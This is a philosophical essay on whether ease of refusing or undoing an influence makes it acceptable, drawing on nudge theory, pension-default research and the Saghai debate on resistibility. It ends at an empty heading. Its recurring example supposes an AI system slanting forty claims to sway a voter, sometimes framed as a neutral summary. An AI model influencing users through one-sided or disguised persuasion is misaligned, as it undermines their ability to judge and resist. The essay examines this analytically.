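# Reversibility and Low Cost of Resistance as Criteria for Acceptable Influence

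## What does it mean to judge influence by how easily it can be refused or undone?

Reversibility and low cost of resistance are two tests for whether it is acceptable to steer another person. Applying them means asking how easily that person could have refused the influence and how easily they could undo it afterwards. Both tests owe much of their prominence to libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people toward their own good if people stay free to opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler developed this view for choices such as whether to join a pension plan, where there is usually something to opt out of. Conversations with AI systems can change what a person believes or wants, and it is much less obvious what opting out of that would involve.

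### Defaults and nudges

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) begins with retirement savings. Most 401(k) plans, a type of American workplace retirement plan, asked new employees to fill in a form if they wanted to join. Several employers instead enrolled everyone automatically unless they opted out. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% under the new rule. Employees received the same information under both rules, and only the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing, had changed.

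Sunstein and Thaler offer several explanations for why the default has such a large effect. Employees may forget or put off filling in even a trivial form. Some probably read the default as advice about what sensible people do. People also tend to value a thing more once it is theirs, and many have no settled preference about saving, so whatever the employer sets up becomes their preference. Employers cannot avoid having some default, since a contribution of zero for employees who do nothing is also a choice. On this view, the employer may as well pick the default that leaves employees better off, which is paternalistic, but the policy is also libertarian because anyone can opt out.

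In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein widened the idea from defaults to any feature of how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. They also required a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015, *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*). In the book's own example, reproduced in *What Is a Nudge?*, putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not.

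How easy or costly it is to refuse an influence is a matter of degree, as Sunstein and Thaler admit. A seat belt law with a large fine is not libertarian, even though a determined driver can still go without a belt and pay the fine. As the expected fine shrinks toward zero, the law approaches a nudge. They describe a continuum in the cost of exit but do not say where on it an influence stops being acceptable. Their general rule is only that people should be able to avoid the planner's suggestion easily.

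### Why a cheap way out matters

One reason is that planners make mistakes. Sunstein and Thaler grant that officials and managers have the same limits of reasoning and self-control as everyone else, and that organised interests put pressure on them. If automatic enrolment is a mistake for a particular employee, perhaps because she has expensive debts to pay off first, she can leave by filling in a form, without having to convince her employer of anything. A large part of this protection's appeal is that it does not depend on the planner's competence or good faith. Planners can also learn from how many people opt out, and one rule of thumb that Sunstein and Thaler suggest is to prefer the arrangement with the fewest opt-outs.

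A planner who is right about most people will still be wrong about some, because people differ. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff mention people who have considered the risks and still smoke willingly or prefer tasty food to healthy food. A nudge toward health pushes them away from what they want. If the nudge is easy to refuse, they can act on their own preferences while it continues to work for others. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, a later restatement, Sunstein holds that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and that those who reject a nudge may well have good reasons.

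The third reason concerns people who were already choosing well. Sunstein and Thaler link their view to the "asymmetric paternalism" of Colin Camerer and colleagues, who favour measures that help people who err while burdening careful choosers very little. Suppose a firm automatically enrols its 100 employees in a savings plan, and 30 of them have good reason not to save. If leaving takes each of them ten minutes, worth $5, the total burden is $150, which is less than the $1,000 a single forgetful colleague might gain from being enrolled. If leaving took a day, worth $200, the burden would be $6,000, and more than six forgetful colleagues would have to gain that much to outweigh it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that resisting a nudge also takes thought, a burden that some economists call a "psychic tax".

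The philosopher Sarah Conly and other defenders of coercive paternalism object to a general right to opt out. They ask why people known to make ruinous mistakes should be left free to keep making them. Sunstein and Thaler reply that planners make mistakes too, and that the right to opt out is a safeguard worth having even where it does some harm. They still allow for mandates where an individual's choice is demonstrably bad for that individual.

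All three reasons assume that the influence leaves the person's judgement roughly as it was. The employee with debts can correct her employer's mistake because she still sees it as a mistake, and the willing smoker can go his own way because he still wants to smoke. An influence that works on the belief or the want itself may stop the person from dissenting, and the option to refuse or undo it is then of little use to him.

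### Four properties behind the word "reversible"

Writers on nudging disagree about whether the condition requires influence to be easy to reverse or easy to avoid. Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, takes ease of reversal to be central to the programme, whereas Sunstein has defended ease of avoidance as the better condition. An older list of conditions for justified paternalism, from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, asks for intervention that is "temporary and reversible", as if the two went together. But an effect can be temporary without being reversible, like a hangover, or reversible without being temporary, like the position of a light switch.

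It helps to separate four properties of an influence: how easily a person can decline it beforehand, whether they can resist it while it is at work, how easily they can go back afterwards, and whether it fades with time alone. An influence can have some of these properties without the others, as two cases show. In the first, an employer enrols a new employee in a pension plan at 3% of pay. In the second, a voter who is mildly against a congestion charge discusses it with an AI system for ten minutes and ends up mildly in favour.

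The voter is imaginary, but the size of the shift is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment on policy issues with 76,977 participants, in which AI systems changed agreement with a statement by 12 percentage points, equivalent to a move from 42 to 54 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Writers disagree about whether such a chat is a nudge at all. Sunstein counts warnings and even GPS devices as nudges, since information predictably changes what people do. *From nudging to budging* cites a House of Lords report that limits nudges to influences on automatic thinking, which excludes open persuasion and simply giving people information. If the narrower definition is right, nobody wrote the "easy and cheap to avoid" condition with conversation in mind, and applying it to conversation requires an argument.

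#### Declining beforehand

How hard it is to opt out of the pension plan depends on the time, money, effort and discomfort involved. Usually an employee fills in one form. The employer can make opting out harder, for instance by requiring a waiting period or a talk with an adviser. Sunstein and Thaler consider both measures compatible with their view.

The voter can leave the chat unopened or close it after a minute, which seems even easier than opting out of the employee's plan. But to refuse the chat's influence, she has to know that it might influence her. The employee learns from her enrolment papers that she will be in the plan unless she objects. The voter may have gone to the AI system for a summary of how the charge would work, without expecting it to change her mind. To refuse the influence, she would also have to give up the summary, which is a real loss if she depends on the system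 for this sort of question.

#### Resisting while it happens

An influence is easy to resist when its target could avoid being moved by it without much effort. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff take a more exact definition from the philosopher Yashar Saghai, in which an influence on someone to do something is substantially noncontrolling when she could easily not do it if she did not want to.

Automatic enrolment works through inaction, so the employee resists it by noticing the deduction and acting. She can do this on any payday, and the deduction looks the same each time. The voter must judge during the conversation whether each claim is true and whether the system has left out something important, on a subject she went there to learn about. People can also miss a slant altogether. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,506 participants wrote about social media with suggestions from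 a biased AI system. The measured change in belief was 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias. Accepting writing suggestions differs from debating a policy, so the figure does not transfer directly, but it shows that people can fail to notice an influence even when it is mild and open to inspection.

#### Going back afterwards

Reversal cost is what it takes to return to an earlier choice, belief or preference once an influence has worked. American law sometimes treats this separately from how hard it is to decline. An older worker whose employer asks her to waive her right to sue for age discrimination must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement and at least seven days after signing to revoke it. People who buy from door-to-door sellers also get three days to cancel.

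The pension has such a procedure. The employee fills in the form, payroll stops the deduction, and her take-home pay returns to what it was. Rebonato worries that her ability to leave may be nominal, since the inertia that kept her in the plan also keeps her from filling in the form. Whether she can recover money already paid in depends on the plan's rules.

The employee can use the form to change an entry in someone else's records, whatever she now thinks about saving. But the voter cannot go back to opposing the congestion charge just by deciding to, because she would need a reason to think her new view is wrong. She can look for one by reading opponents of the charge or asking a different system to argue the other side, but this is a second round of persuasion and may leave her with any view, including stronger support for the charge. She also may not remember her old view precisely, and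 she has little motive to try to recover it because she now thinks the new one is correct.

Defaults can change preferences too, so the contrast is not sharp. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which law students considered job offers under different vacation laws. When the law guaranteed two weeks, the median student would give up $6,000 in salary for two more. When the law gave them the extra two weeks by default, the median student wanted $13,000 to part with them. Even in this standard case for libertarian paternalism, an opt-out form would let a student trade the weeks away but would not return their valuation to $6,000.

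#### Fading on its own

A pension default continues until the employee or the employer changes it. Madrian and Shea found that a majority of automatically enrolled employees stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, although fewer than 1% of employees hired before automatic enrollment began had chosen that rate.

The voter's new opinion might well weaken as she forgets the arguments and hears others, so in this respect the chat may be the less binding of the two. How much the opinion fades is an empirical question, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is evidence against assuming that it will. Fading is also a poor substitute for being able to undo the influence. The voter does not control when it happens, it weakens the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones, and it comes too late if the referendum is the next morning.

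### Persuasion and manipulation

The voter's case would look different if the AI system had tricked her, so the difference between persuasion and manipulation matters. Persuasion broadly means attempting to change attitudes or behaviour. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities in how people form judgements, often covertly. Bengio and colleagues emphasise awareness. They describe manipulation as influencing someone without that person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest argument so that the person authentically endorses the new belief.

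These definitions only partly overlap. A relative who openly uses guilt to pressure someone exploits a vulnerability but hides nothing, so he is a manipulator on one account and perhaps not on the other. The definitions roughly share the idea of influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious in practice, and there is a separate dispute over whether the definition should include resistance to later reconsideration.

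Some writers already use the ability to opt out to help separate acceptable influence from manipulation by chatbots. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots that support patients in the European Union, lists the principle that nudges should remain optional and preserve the user's choice. Inviting a patient to start hand exercises now or later meets this principle, while warning her that recovery will fail unless she starts now counts as manipulation. The same list also rules out telling a patient that medication ensures she will never have another stroke, but under a different principle, that expectations should reflect real benefits and risks. The opt-out test works for the exercises because the patient can put off an action, but she has no comparable option with a claim she has already read and believed.

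## What makes an influence easy to resist?

A person who cannot easily undo an influence might still have been able to resist it at the time. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) points out that Thaler and Sunstein required nudges to be easy to avoid but admitted to having no clear definition of "easily avoided". He proposed his own definition, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed in the same issue as replies from five commentators. Most later philosophical writing on resisting nudges starts from this exchange.

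### Why open options are not enough

On the simplest view, an influence preserves freedom of choice if it removes no options. Saghai calls this preserving the choice-set, and he compares the options a person has under the influence with those she had before it. The philosopher Wertheimer objects in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?* that removing a few unimportant options may help someone who feels overwhelmed by her options. Saghai agrees in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, and says the options worth protecting are those that lead to further options, such as universities rather than toothpaste brands.

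An influence can leave every option open and still be hard to resist, because it can change how attractive the options look. In one experiment that Saghai discusses, investigators falsely suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Afterwards, participants liked asparagus more and would pay more for it. They could still refuse it, but the investigators had changed their taste by deceiving them.

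Saghai holds that a nudge must leave the options open and also be substantially noncontrolling, meaning that the person could easily not do what it steers her towards if she did not want to. This second condition builds on work by the ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who place influences on a continuum, with coercion at the controlling end and persuasion by reasons at the other. Saghai calls an influence that leaves the options open but fails the second condition a "behavioural prod". A default or a way of framing a choice can be a nudge or a prod, depending on how much control it exerts.

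### Saghai's conditions

An influence is easily resistible, for Saghai, if a person who does not want to go along with it can oppose the pressure without effort. He breaks this ability into three parts:

1. She can become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She can hold back the inclination that the influence has triggered.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances make it much harder for her to do these things with relatively little effort.

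A person can notice an influence without being told about it. Saghai cites psychological work on unconscious monitoring processes that compare what a person is doing with what she is trying to do and draw her attention to a mismatch. A vegetarian who reaches absent-mindedly for the sausages, for example, will probably notice. These processes are most reliable when the person has strong and settled preferences, goals or beliefs. The ability to hold back includes both willpower and the ability to stop a hasty inference.

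The condition about circumstances matters most in practice. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, deference to a perceived authority and cognitive load (the amount a person has to process at once) can all make resistance harder. Saghai's example is a television advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. He thinks viewers can resist it, but not easily. For public policy, he judges effort by the average person in the target group, so misleading statistics might count as easy to resist when aimed at mathematicians but not when aimed at the general public.

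Saghai also distinguishes influences by what the person wanted beforehand. Some go against an existing aim, some help a person act on one, and others create an aim where there was none. He thinks his criterion does not apply to the last kind, because an indifferent person has no contrary wish to act on. He does not count these influences as nudges, but he does not call them substantially controlling either.

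Rational persuasion falls outside the criterion for a different reason. It leads a person to a belief or intention while she can evaluate the reasons for it, and Saghai counts it as fully noncontrolling. She may be unable to answer a good argument even though the person offering it puts no irresistible pressure on her.

### Influences that change what a person wants

Welch (2013), in *Shifting the concept of nudge*, argues that the words "if she did not want to" restrict nudges to influences that go against a person's preferences. Nudges could then never be instances of libertarian paternalism, which is meant to serve people's own aims. Saghai replies that libertarian paternalism can still justify nudges that are done for the person's benefit and whose aim she endorses, or would endorse if fully rational. This reply works well for people with conflicting desires. A smoker who would rather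 quit still wants a cigarette now, and that desire could lead her to resist an anti-smoking nudge even though she endorses its aim.

Welch also objected that Saghai's definition of easy resistibility was inconsistent with his account of the ability to resist easily. The two do give different results for someone with no prior view. She may be rested, alert and quite capable of holding back, and so have all three parts of the ability, but lack the contrary wish that the definition presupposes. Saghai stood by his view but reworded it to say that a person can easily resist an influence if and only if nothing weakens her capacities to oppose it or significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of them. He conceded to Welch that influences which create a new aim may or may not be easily resistible. The new wording removes the inconsistency, but it remains unclear how anyone would find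 out whether a person with no prior view could have resisted.

Wertheimer asks whether an influence can be easy to resist but rarely resisted. Saghai gives no direct answer, but his definition allows this because it concerns what people could do if they wanted to. Suppose moving fruit to eye level raises the number of diners who take it from 40 in 100 to 90 in 100. The 50 extra diners may have been indifferent between fruit and cake, and so had no reason to resist. Or they may have wanted cake and found the fruit hard to pass up. The increase is the same in both cases, so it does not show how easy the placement was to resist. To find that out, one would have to look only at diners who clearly wanted cake, and see how many took it and how much effort that required.

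This assumes that their wants do not change. Wertheimer also describes a man with diabetes who has resisted all attempts to get him to exercise. Someone tells him that diabetes may cause impotence, and now he wants to exercise. He could easily not exercise if he did not want to, but the same would be true if a hypnotist had given him the desire. The criterion is useful here only if it refers to what he wanted before the warning. The warning would then count as easy to resist if he could easily have heard it without changing his mind.

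Saghai did not address this case in his reply either. His original account suggests that the warning is rational persuasion and does not control the man at all, provided that he can judge whether it is true and what it means for him. That seems right for a single medical fact that he can raise with his doctor. But the answer depends on the man's ability to evaluate what he hears, which differs from his ability to refuse to exercise.

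The philosopher Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, doubts that it matters whether people can still act as they did before. He imagines a healthy-eating campaign after which people who used to have a Big Mac for breakfast could not bring themselves to eat one even if they wanted to. The campaign is substantially controlling by Saghai's criterion, but Bovens sees nothing wrong with it. He says the same of a campaign that leaves parents who used to hit their children in rage unable to do so.

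Bovens cares about how the change happens. Diners who come to appreciate the healthy food at eye level do so through their own choices, whereas people who see subliminal images play no part in bringing about the change. Saghai defends his view by arguing that control is morally relevant but isn't what makes an influence wrong. He can therefore call both campaigns controlling and still approve of them. This is consistent, but it means that an influence can be acceptable even if it fails his criterion.

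### Lies and what the target has to notice

Someone who hears a false statistic from a trusted source can still doubt it but has no cue to do so. Gerald Dworkin, whose reply dealt with lying, misleading statements and failure to disclose, objected that Saghai had overlooked the difference between having the capacity to resist and exercising it. Saghai agreed that deception leaves the capacity intact but may undermine its exercise, and he reworded his definition to cover both. He also agreed that whether a particular deception is easy to resist is an empirical question. This was a concession, because he had earlier inferred from the asparagus suggestion's deceptiveness alone that it was not easy to resist.

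Truth may also affect how easy an influence is to resist. Saghai discusses a campaign at Montana universities which accurately told students that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. He says at one point that the campaign qualifies as a nudge, although he omits it from his final list. A version with inflated figures would not qualify, because students expect the authority to be truthful and so find it harder not to believe it.

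Wertheimer does not see why the accuracy of the figure should matter, since the students' wish to conform seems to be what influences them in both versions. He has a point, because students would trust the true figure as readily as the false one and would be no more likely to check it. The falsehood makes it worse for them to go along with the campaign, but it does not obviously make the campaign harder to resist. Saghai's better argument is that quick judgements tend to serve people well when the information around them is accurate and badly when it is misleading. That is a good reason to care about truth, but it has more to do with how reliable the students' judgement is than with how easily they could have resisted.

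Bovens thinks that awareness is easier than Saghai supposes. A person needs to notice only that someone is pressing her in some way, and she can do this without knowing that what she is told is false. Anyone can see what an advertiser is trying to do when pretty pictures accompany a list of side effects. Bovens thinks that a person can just as easily recognise pressure when someone tells her that she used to like asparagus.

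Saghai disagrees about the asparagus case. The investigators had presented their questionnaires as part of a study of food preferences and personality so that participants would not suspect anyone of trying to change their tastes. Saghai seems right here, because the participants knew they had heard a claim, but that does not mean they noticed an attempt to influence them.

Bovens uses another imagined case to show that noticing an influence is not enough either. A health secretary announces a campaign of subliminal images and publishes a list of which images appear in which shows. Viewers can find out exactly how they are being influenced, but Bovens expects them to be upset if the images lead them to become organ donors. He thinks they would be upset because they had no part in the change. Saghai could add that knowing about an image does not help a viewer resist its effect.

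### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) reject the claim that a nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it. This claim is a premise in an argument that permissible nudges must be transparent. The other premises are that a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, and that a person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

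A person may see that the pudding is at eye level without knowing that its position makes people more likely to take it, or that someone put it there for that purpose. De Marco and Douglas hold that she can still easily resist the nudge, even if she could not easily find out either fact.

In an example from De Marco and Douglas, Giovanni runs a company and wants his workers to buy the more expensive, unhealthy snacks in its cafeteria. He orders the cafeteria staff to put unhealthy food at eye level without telling the office workers. Liliana, who is on a diet, feels a bit tempted by the chocolate pudding, partly because of its position. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception will make the next one easier, and she takes the salad. *Awareness of a Nudge is not Required for Resistance of a Nudge*, which gives a shorter version of the example, adds that Giovanni took great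 trouble to hide his intentions, so Liliana could not easily have discovered them. It seems natural to say that she resisted the nudge and that doing so was easy.

One might object that she resisted only the temptation, since resisting a nudge requires an intention to act against it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistance of this kind would matter little morally. Suppose that a cafeteria promotes salad, and a diner who doesn't know this easily takes the pudding she would have taken anyway. It is hard to believe that the nudge wronged her merely because she could not intend to defy it. De Marco and Douglas propose that a person resists a nudge if she intentionally does something contrary to what it is meant to make her do. This is only a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to resist.

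The case counts against Saghai's original conditions, which require that Liliana be able to notice the pressure. It counts less clearly against his later version, which describes the relevant capacity as recognising, perhaps nonconsciously, a conflict between one's goal and one's response. Liliana recognises such a conflict when she finds that she wants pudding while on a diet, and she can do so without knowing anything about Giovanni. The accounts may well agree, then, about her and about other people whose settled goals conflict with a temptation.

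De Marco and Douglas also doubt that disclosure reliably makes resistance easier. An employer might tell staff that it enrols them in a pension by default to increase their savings. Some staff may take this as expert advice and find it harder to opt out. The limited research so far has often found that disclosure does not change how well a nudge works.

### What resisting is an ability to do

Giovanni wants people to buy pudding, and its position makes them more likely to, so Liliana resists both him and the placement when she takes the salad. In *Resisting Nudges*, De Marco describes two cafeterias where a diner can resist the placement without resisting the manager. In the first, the manager doesn't know that placement affects choices and flips a coin, which puts the salad at eye level. In the second, the manager wants to sell pudding but puts the salad at eye level because he misread a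 memo and thinks people avoid food there. The salad's position has the same effect in both cafeterias. A diner who buys pudding in the second cafeteria resists that effect but does what the manager hoped. In the first, a diner can resist only the influence itself, because the manager wasn't attempting to influence anyone.

De Marco concludes that resisting an attempt to influence means acting contrary to the intention behind it, but he does not settle what it means to resist the influence itself. Asking what the influencer would intend if he knew the effect may not help, because people who know the same facts can intend different things. One restaurant owner prints calorie counts to help customers make informed choices, while another prints them to get customers to eat less. If a customer reads the counts and orders the largest burger, the menu has affected her in the same way in both restaurants,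 but she has defied only the owner who wanted her to eat less.

### A conversation with forty factual claims

Most of these cases concern what people do. We can see how the accounts handle what people believe by returning to the voter who is mildly against a congestion charge and asks an AI system for a summary. Suppose that in ten minutes the system makes 40 factual claims about traffic, air quality and shop takings, nearly all in favour of the charge. The numbers are invented, but in experiments, AI systems that made more factual claims also tended to persuade more.

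Open options are not enough to make an influence easy to resist. The voter can end the conversation whenever she likes and still vote either way, but ending it only stops further claims. To resist the claims she has already read, she has to check or discount them.

The claims arrive every 15 seconds on average, but if she needs three minutes to check each one, checking all 40 will take her two hours. If four of the claims are false and she checks only five, picked at random, the chance that all five are true is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or about 57%. More often than not, she would find nothing wrong and have some reason to trust the rest more. Even checking all 40 would not show her what the system left out.

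Discounting is quicker but crude. If the voter halves the weight she gives every claim, she gives too little to the 36 true ones and still too much to the four false ones. Saghai describes a similar difficulty with a political campaign that spins statistics to discredit a candidate. A person may sense that something is wrong and easily withhold belief. But if she does not know enough about statistics to interpret the figures herself, she may rely on a misleading rule of thumb and form a false belief anyway.

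On Saghai's account, the verdict depends on whether the voter can evaluate the claims. If she can, the conversation is rational persuasion and does not control her at all. She is under little time pressure, since she can scroll back and ask for sources. But 40 claims are a heavy cognitive load, and if she cannot assess them, she may go by how knowledgeable the system seems. Because she opposes the charge only mildly, she is also less likely to notice a conflict with her own view. The conversation is therefore probably not easy for an average voter to resist, although it might be for a transport economist.

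Bovens's weaker awareness condition is easier to meet. If the system is plainly arguing for the charge, the voter can notice the pressure without knowing which claims are false. Bovens might also count her as a coauthor of her new opinion, since she asked the questions and thought about the answers. If the system presents its case as a neutral summary, she is closer to the participants in the asparagus experiment and may not notice any pressure.

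Under the condition that De Marco and Douglas propose, she resists if she intentionally votes against the charge. Voting against it takes no more effort than voting for it, so the conversation's influence on her vote looks easy to resist, even if she never suspects a slant. But she may find it easy to vote no and still be unable to judge the claims, which is where their approach differs most from Saghai's.

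But De Marco and Douglas's condition is about acts and omissions, and the voter cannot drop a belief at will. Liliana could leave the pudding while still wanting it because she was on a diet. The voter could vote against the charge while believing that it would work, but she would have little reason to.

De Marco's distinction matters here too. One developer might build the system to inform voters, and another might build an identical one to win votes for the charge. A voter who reads all 40 claims and votes no has resisted the second developer's attempt, but her beliefs about traffic may have changed just as much as if she had used the first developer's system. A system may also favour the charge without anyone intending it to, in which case there is no attempt to resist. We can still ask whether she could easily have resisted the influence itself, which for beliefs probably depends on how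 well she can assess what she reads. If the system had made five claims and given a source for each, she could have checked them all in 15 minutes.

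## Is a cheap way out worth much if few people take it?

Many people stay with a default they could leave in ten minutes. Sunstein (2013) discusses this problem for his own view in *The Storrs Lectures*, under the heading "Of Easy Reversibility". The biases that make nudges work also make them harder to reverse in practice than in theory. In theory, reversal is easy because nudges put no material cost on any option. Smokers can ignore a graphic warning, and shoppers can walk to the back of the store for the fatty food. Yet people let subscriptions renew for magazines they no longer enjoy, and they accept tracking by a website when one click might stop it. Sunstein grants that easy reversibility might then seem "a bit of rhetoric, even a fraud", and that a self-interested or malevolent government could exploit people's inertia.

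He still concludes that the freedom to opt out, though "no panacea", is a real safeguard, because a number of people do leave defaults that serve them badly. Research on defaults partly supports this empirical claim.

### How strongly defaults hold people

Automatic enrolment in the pension plan described earlier raised participation, and many of the new participants kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) attribute this reliance on the defaults to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. Few earlier employees had chosen the same combination, so it is unlikely that most of the new participants wanted it independently of the default.

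Defaults have large effects elsewhere too, though not everywhere. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. When the choice was yes or no, making "yes" the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Because the effects varied so much, the average is a poor guide to how strongly any particular default will influence people's choices.

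### Do people leave bad defaults?

Sunstein supports his claim that they do by citing *The Limitations of Defaults* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2010), which studied a large British firm. The firm set new employees' contributions at 12% of pay by default, and they could cut this to as little as 4%. It matched only the part between 12% and 18% of pay, pound for pound.

This made 12% an odd rate to choose. Consider an employee who earns £30,000 and contributes £3,600 at the default rate. If she goes up to 18%, she contributes £1,800 more and her employer matches it. If she goes down to 4%, she keeps £2,400 more of her pay, before tax, and loses no matching money. Anyone willing to go from 11% to 12% without a match would normally also be willing to go to 13%, where the employer matches the increase.

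In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) report that 25% of employees were still at the 12% default a year after they joined, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. The comparison is between different firms, so other differences may explain some of the gap. The gap still fits Sunstein's view that people are more likely to leave a default that suits them badly. But a quarter of employees spent a year at a rate that was probably wrong for them, even though they could have changed it.

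People can also undo much of a default's effect without opting out of it. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues analysed nine American workplace pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Employees often change jobs, and many withdraw a large part of their savings when they do. Some of the plans also raised employees' contributions automatically unless they objected, but only 40% of those employees had an increase on the first scheduled date. A high enrolment rate can therefore exaggerate how much a default changes people's finances.

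### Who stays behind

People who stay in a bad default tend to be poorer. At the British firm, those who stayed at the 12% default earned about a third less than Beshears and colleagues would have predicted from everyone else's salaries and contribution rates. For example, if people who deliberately chose about 12% typically earned £45,000, those who stayed at the default would have earned about £30,000.

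Beshears and colleagues suggest that low earners face higher psychological barriers to making an active decision. They also note that high earners had a strong financial reason to leave the default. The full match was worth £5,400 a year to someone earning £90,000 but only £1,800 to someone earning £30,000, so part of the difference may reflect the size of the reward.

Low earners staying at the default would matter less if it suited them. David Laibson, one of the researchers, told PLANSPONSOR in *What Happens When Default Rates Are High?* that low-income households do not need to contribute 12% of their income to a workplace plan, because Social Security replaces much of their income in retirement. His argument is about the American system, so it may not apply to the employees of a British firm. If a similar argument holds there, the people most likely to stay at the default were those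 it suited least.

A fraud case gives clearer evidence, since hardly anyone would want to stay enrolled. Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017), in *Knowing when to Quit*, studied a fraudulent subscription programme after a government lawsuit. For some customers, cancellation became the default, and 99.8% of their subscriptions ended. Others had to cancel for themselves, and only about 36% did.

Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, reports that customers in poorer, less educated neighbourhoods were 23% less likely to cancel when they had to act. Yet before the lawsuit they had been 30% more likely to cancel than customers in richer areas. They were evidently able to cancel, and the complicated letters sent after the lawsuit may have stopped them. Alternatively, the most attentive customers in poorer areas may have already left, so those who remained were less likely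 to respond to any letter.

In a later summary of the research, Letzler and colleagues argue that setting the right default can help poorer consumers more than richer ones. Both studies point to income and schooling, but neither shows how much the people who stayed knew about their options.

### Nominal and effective reversibility

Rebonato worries that people may be free to leave in name only, and he draws on libertarian paternalists' own claims about human psychology. Automatic enrolment achieves much only if people have a strong bias toward the status quo, and that same bias makes leaving harder than the short opt-out form suggests. The ability to opt out is therefore less reassuring when the nudge is more effective.

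Sunstein accepts that the objection has force, but replies that people will still reject a default that works out very badly for them. The objection and the reply can both be right. Suppose opting out takes an employee ten minutes, a nominal cost of $5, but she behaves as if it cost $300, which is the effective cost. She will leave a default that she expects to cost her $1,000 but stay in one that she expects to cost her $200. The opt-out then protects her from the planner's large mistakes but not the smaller ones. Small losses can also add up. Losing $20 a month never seems bad enough to justify filling out a form, but it comes to $2,400 over ten years.

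How hard it is in practice to leave the plan probably varies from person to person, which would help explain why low earners are more likely to stay. An employer who judges the plan by the length of the form will miss any such differences.

Glaeser (2006) raises a similar worry in *Paternalism and Psychology*, arguing that if soft paternalism changes behaviour, its errors can do as much damage as those of taxes and bans. He adds that officials have less reason than the individual to find out what is good for her. The claim about damage is too strong for defaults, because a mandatory 12% contribution would have bound all the employees at the British firm, whereas only a quarter were still at the default after a year.

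But Glaeser is mainly concerned with soft paternalism that changes beliefs, such as public health campaigns, and his argument is stronger there. A person whom a campaign has wrongly frightened about a food can still buy it, but no opt-out form would remove her fear. Even people who ignore the campaign and keep eating the food may enjoy it less. Glaeser compares this loss to a tax that raises no revenue.

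Glaeser adds that soft paternalism is harder for the public to monitor, because voters can see the size of a tax more easily than the slant of a message. Sunstein answers that governments should do all their nudging in public and open it to scrutiny in advance where they can. He points out that automatic enrolment and graphic cigarette warnings are both plainly visible. This is a reasonable answer about accountability, because visibility gives voters a chance to correct a bad default for everyone, but it does less for an employee who is already in the plan and keeps putting off the opt-out form.

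### Will the way out stay cheap?

Opting out may also become harder over time. In *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, the economist Glen Whitman argues that gentle nudges risk sliding into coercion. He lists proposals from the literature in order of severity, from automatic enrolment that people can easily leave, to defaults they can waive only through a cumbersome legal procedure, to rules nobody can waive. The hurdles to opting out can range from signing a waiver to hiring a lawyer and attending hours of seminars.

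Whitman's explanation is that people tolerate small changes and like to choose a middle option. Automatic enrolment with an exit looks moderate today, but once it is standard, it becomes the permissive end of the range and something stricter looks moderate. Sunstein and Thaler describe a continuum in how burdensome it is to opt out, which makes this shift easier because it has no obvious stopping point. If officials lengthened a ten-minute opt-out procedure by 20% at each of ten reviews, it would take about an hour, though each change would seem small.

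Whitman quotes a passage from *Nudge* in which Sunstein and Thaler answer the slippery-slope objection by saying that governments should take worthwhile first steps and "do whatever it takes to pour sand on the slope". Whitman thinks this repeats the mistake they find in consumers, who take a benefit now and play down the later harm. In a response published with Whitman's essay, Thaler calls the fear of a slippery slope a phobia and says that he and Sunstein want people to keep their freedom to choose at as low a cost as possible.

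In his answer, Thaler says what he would support but not what later officials would do. Whitman, on the other side, shows that a slide is possible without showing that it is likely. His list combines proposals from different scholars, and he admits that not all of those scholars support every item. His main historical example is the spread of smoking bans from aeroplanes to bars and restaurants. Glaeser also uses cigarettes as an example in the Cato Institute's *Paternalism and Psychology*, a short version of his article, where he predicts that soft paternalism will increase support for the hard kind. But smoking in a bar harms other people, so governments had reasons other than paternalism to ban it. Fixing a maximum opt-out time in advance would be a more definite safeguard than a promise to resist later steps, because officials would have to break a stated rule to make opting out harder.

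### What a low opt-out rate can mean

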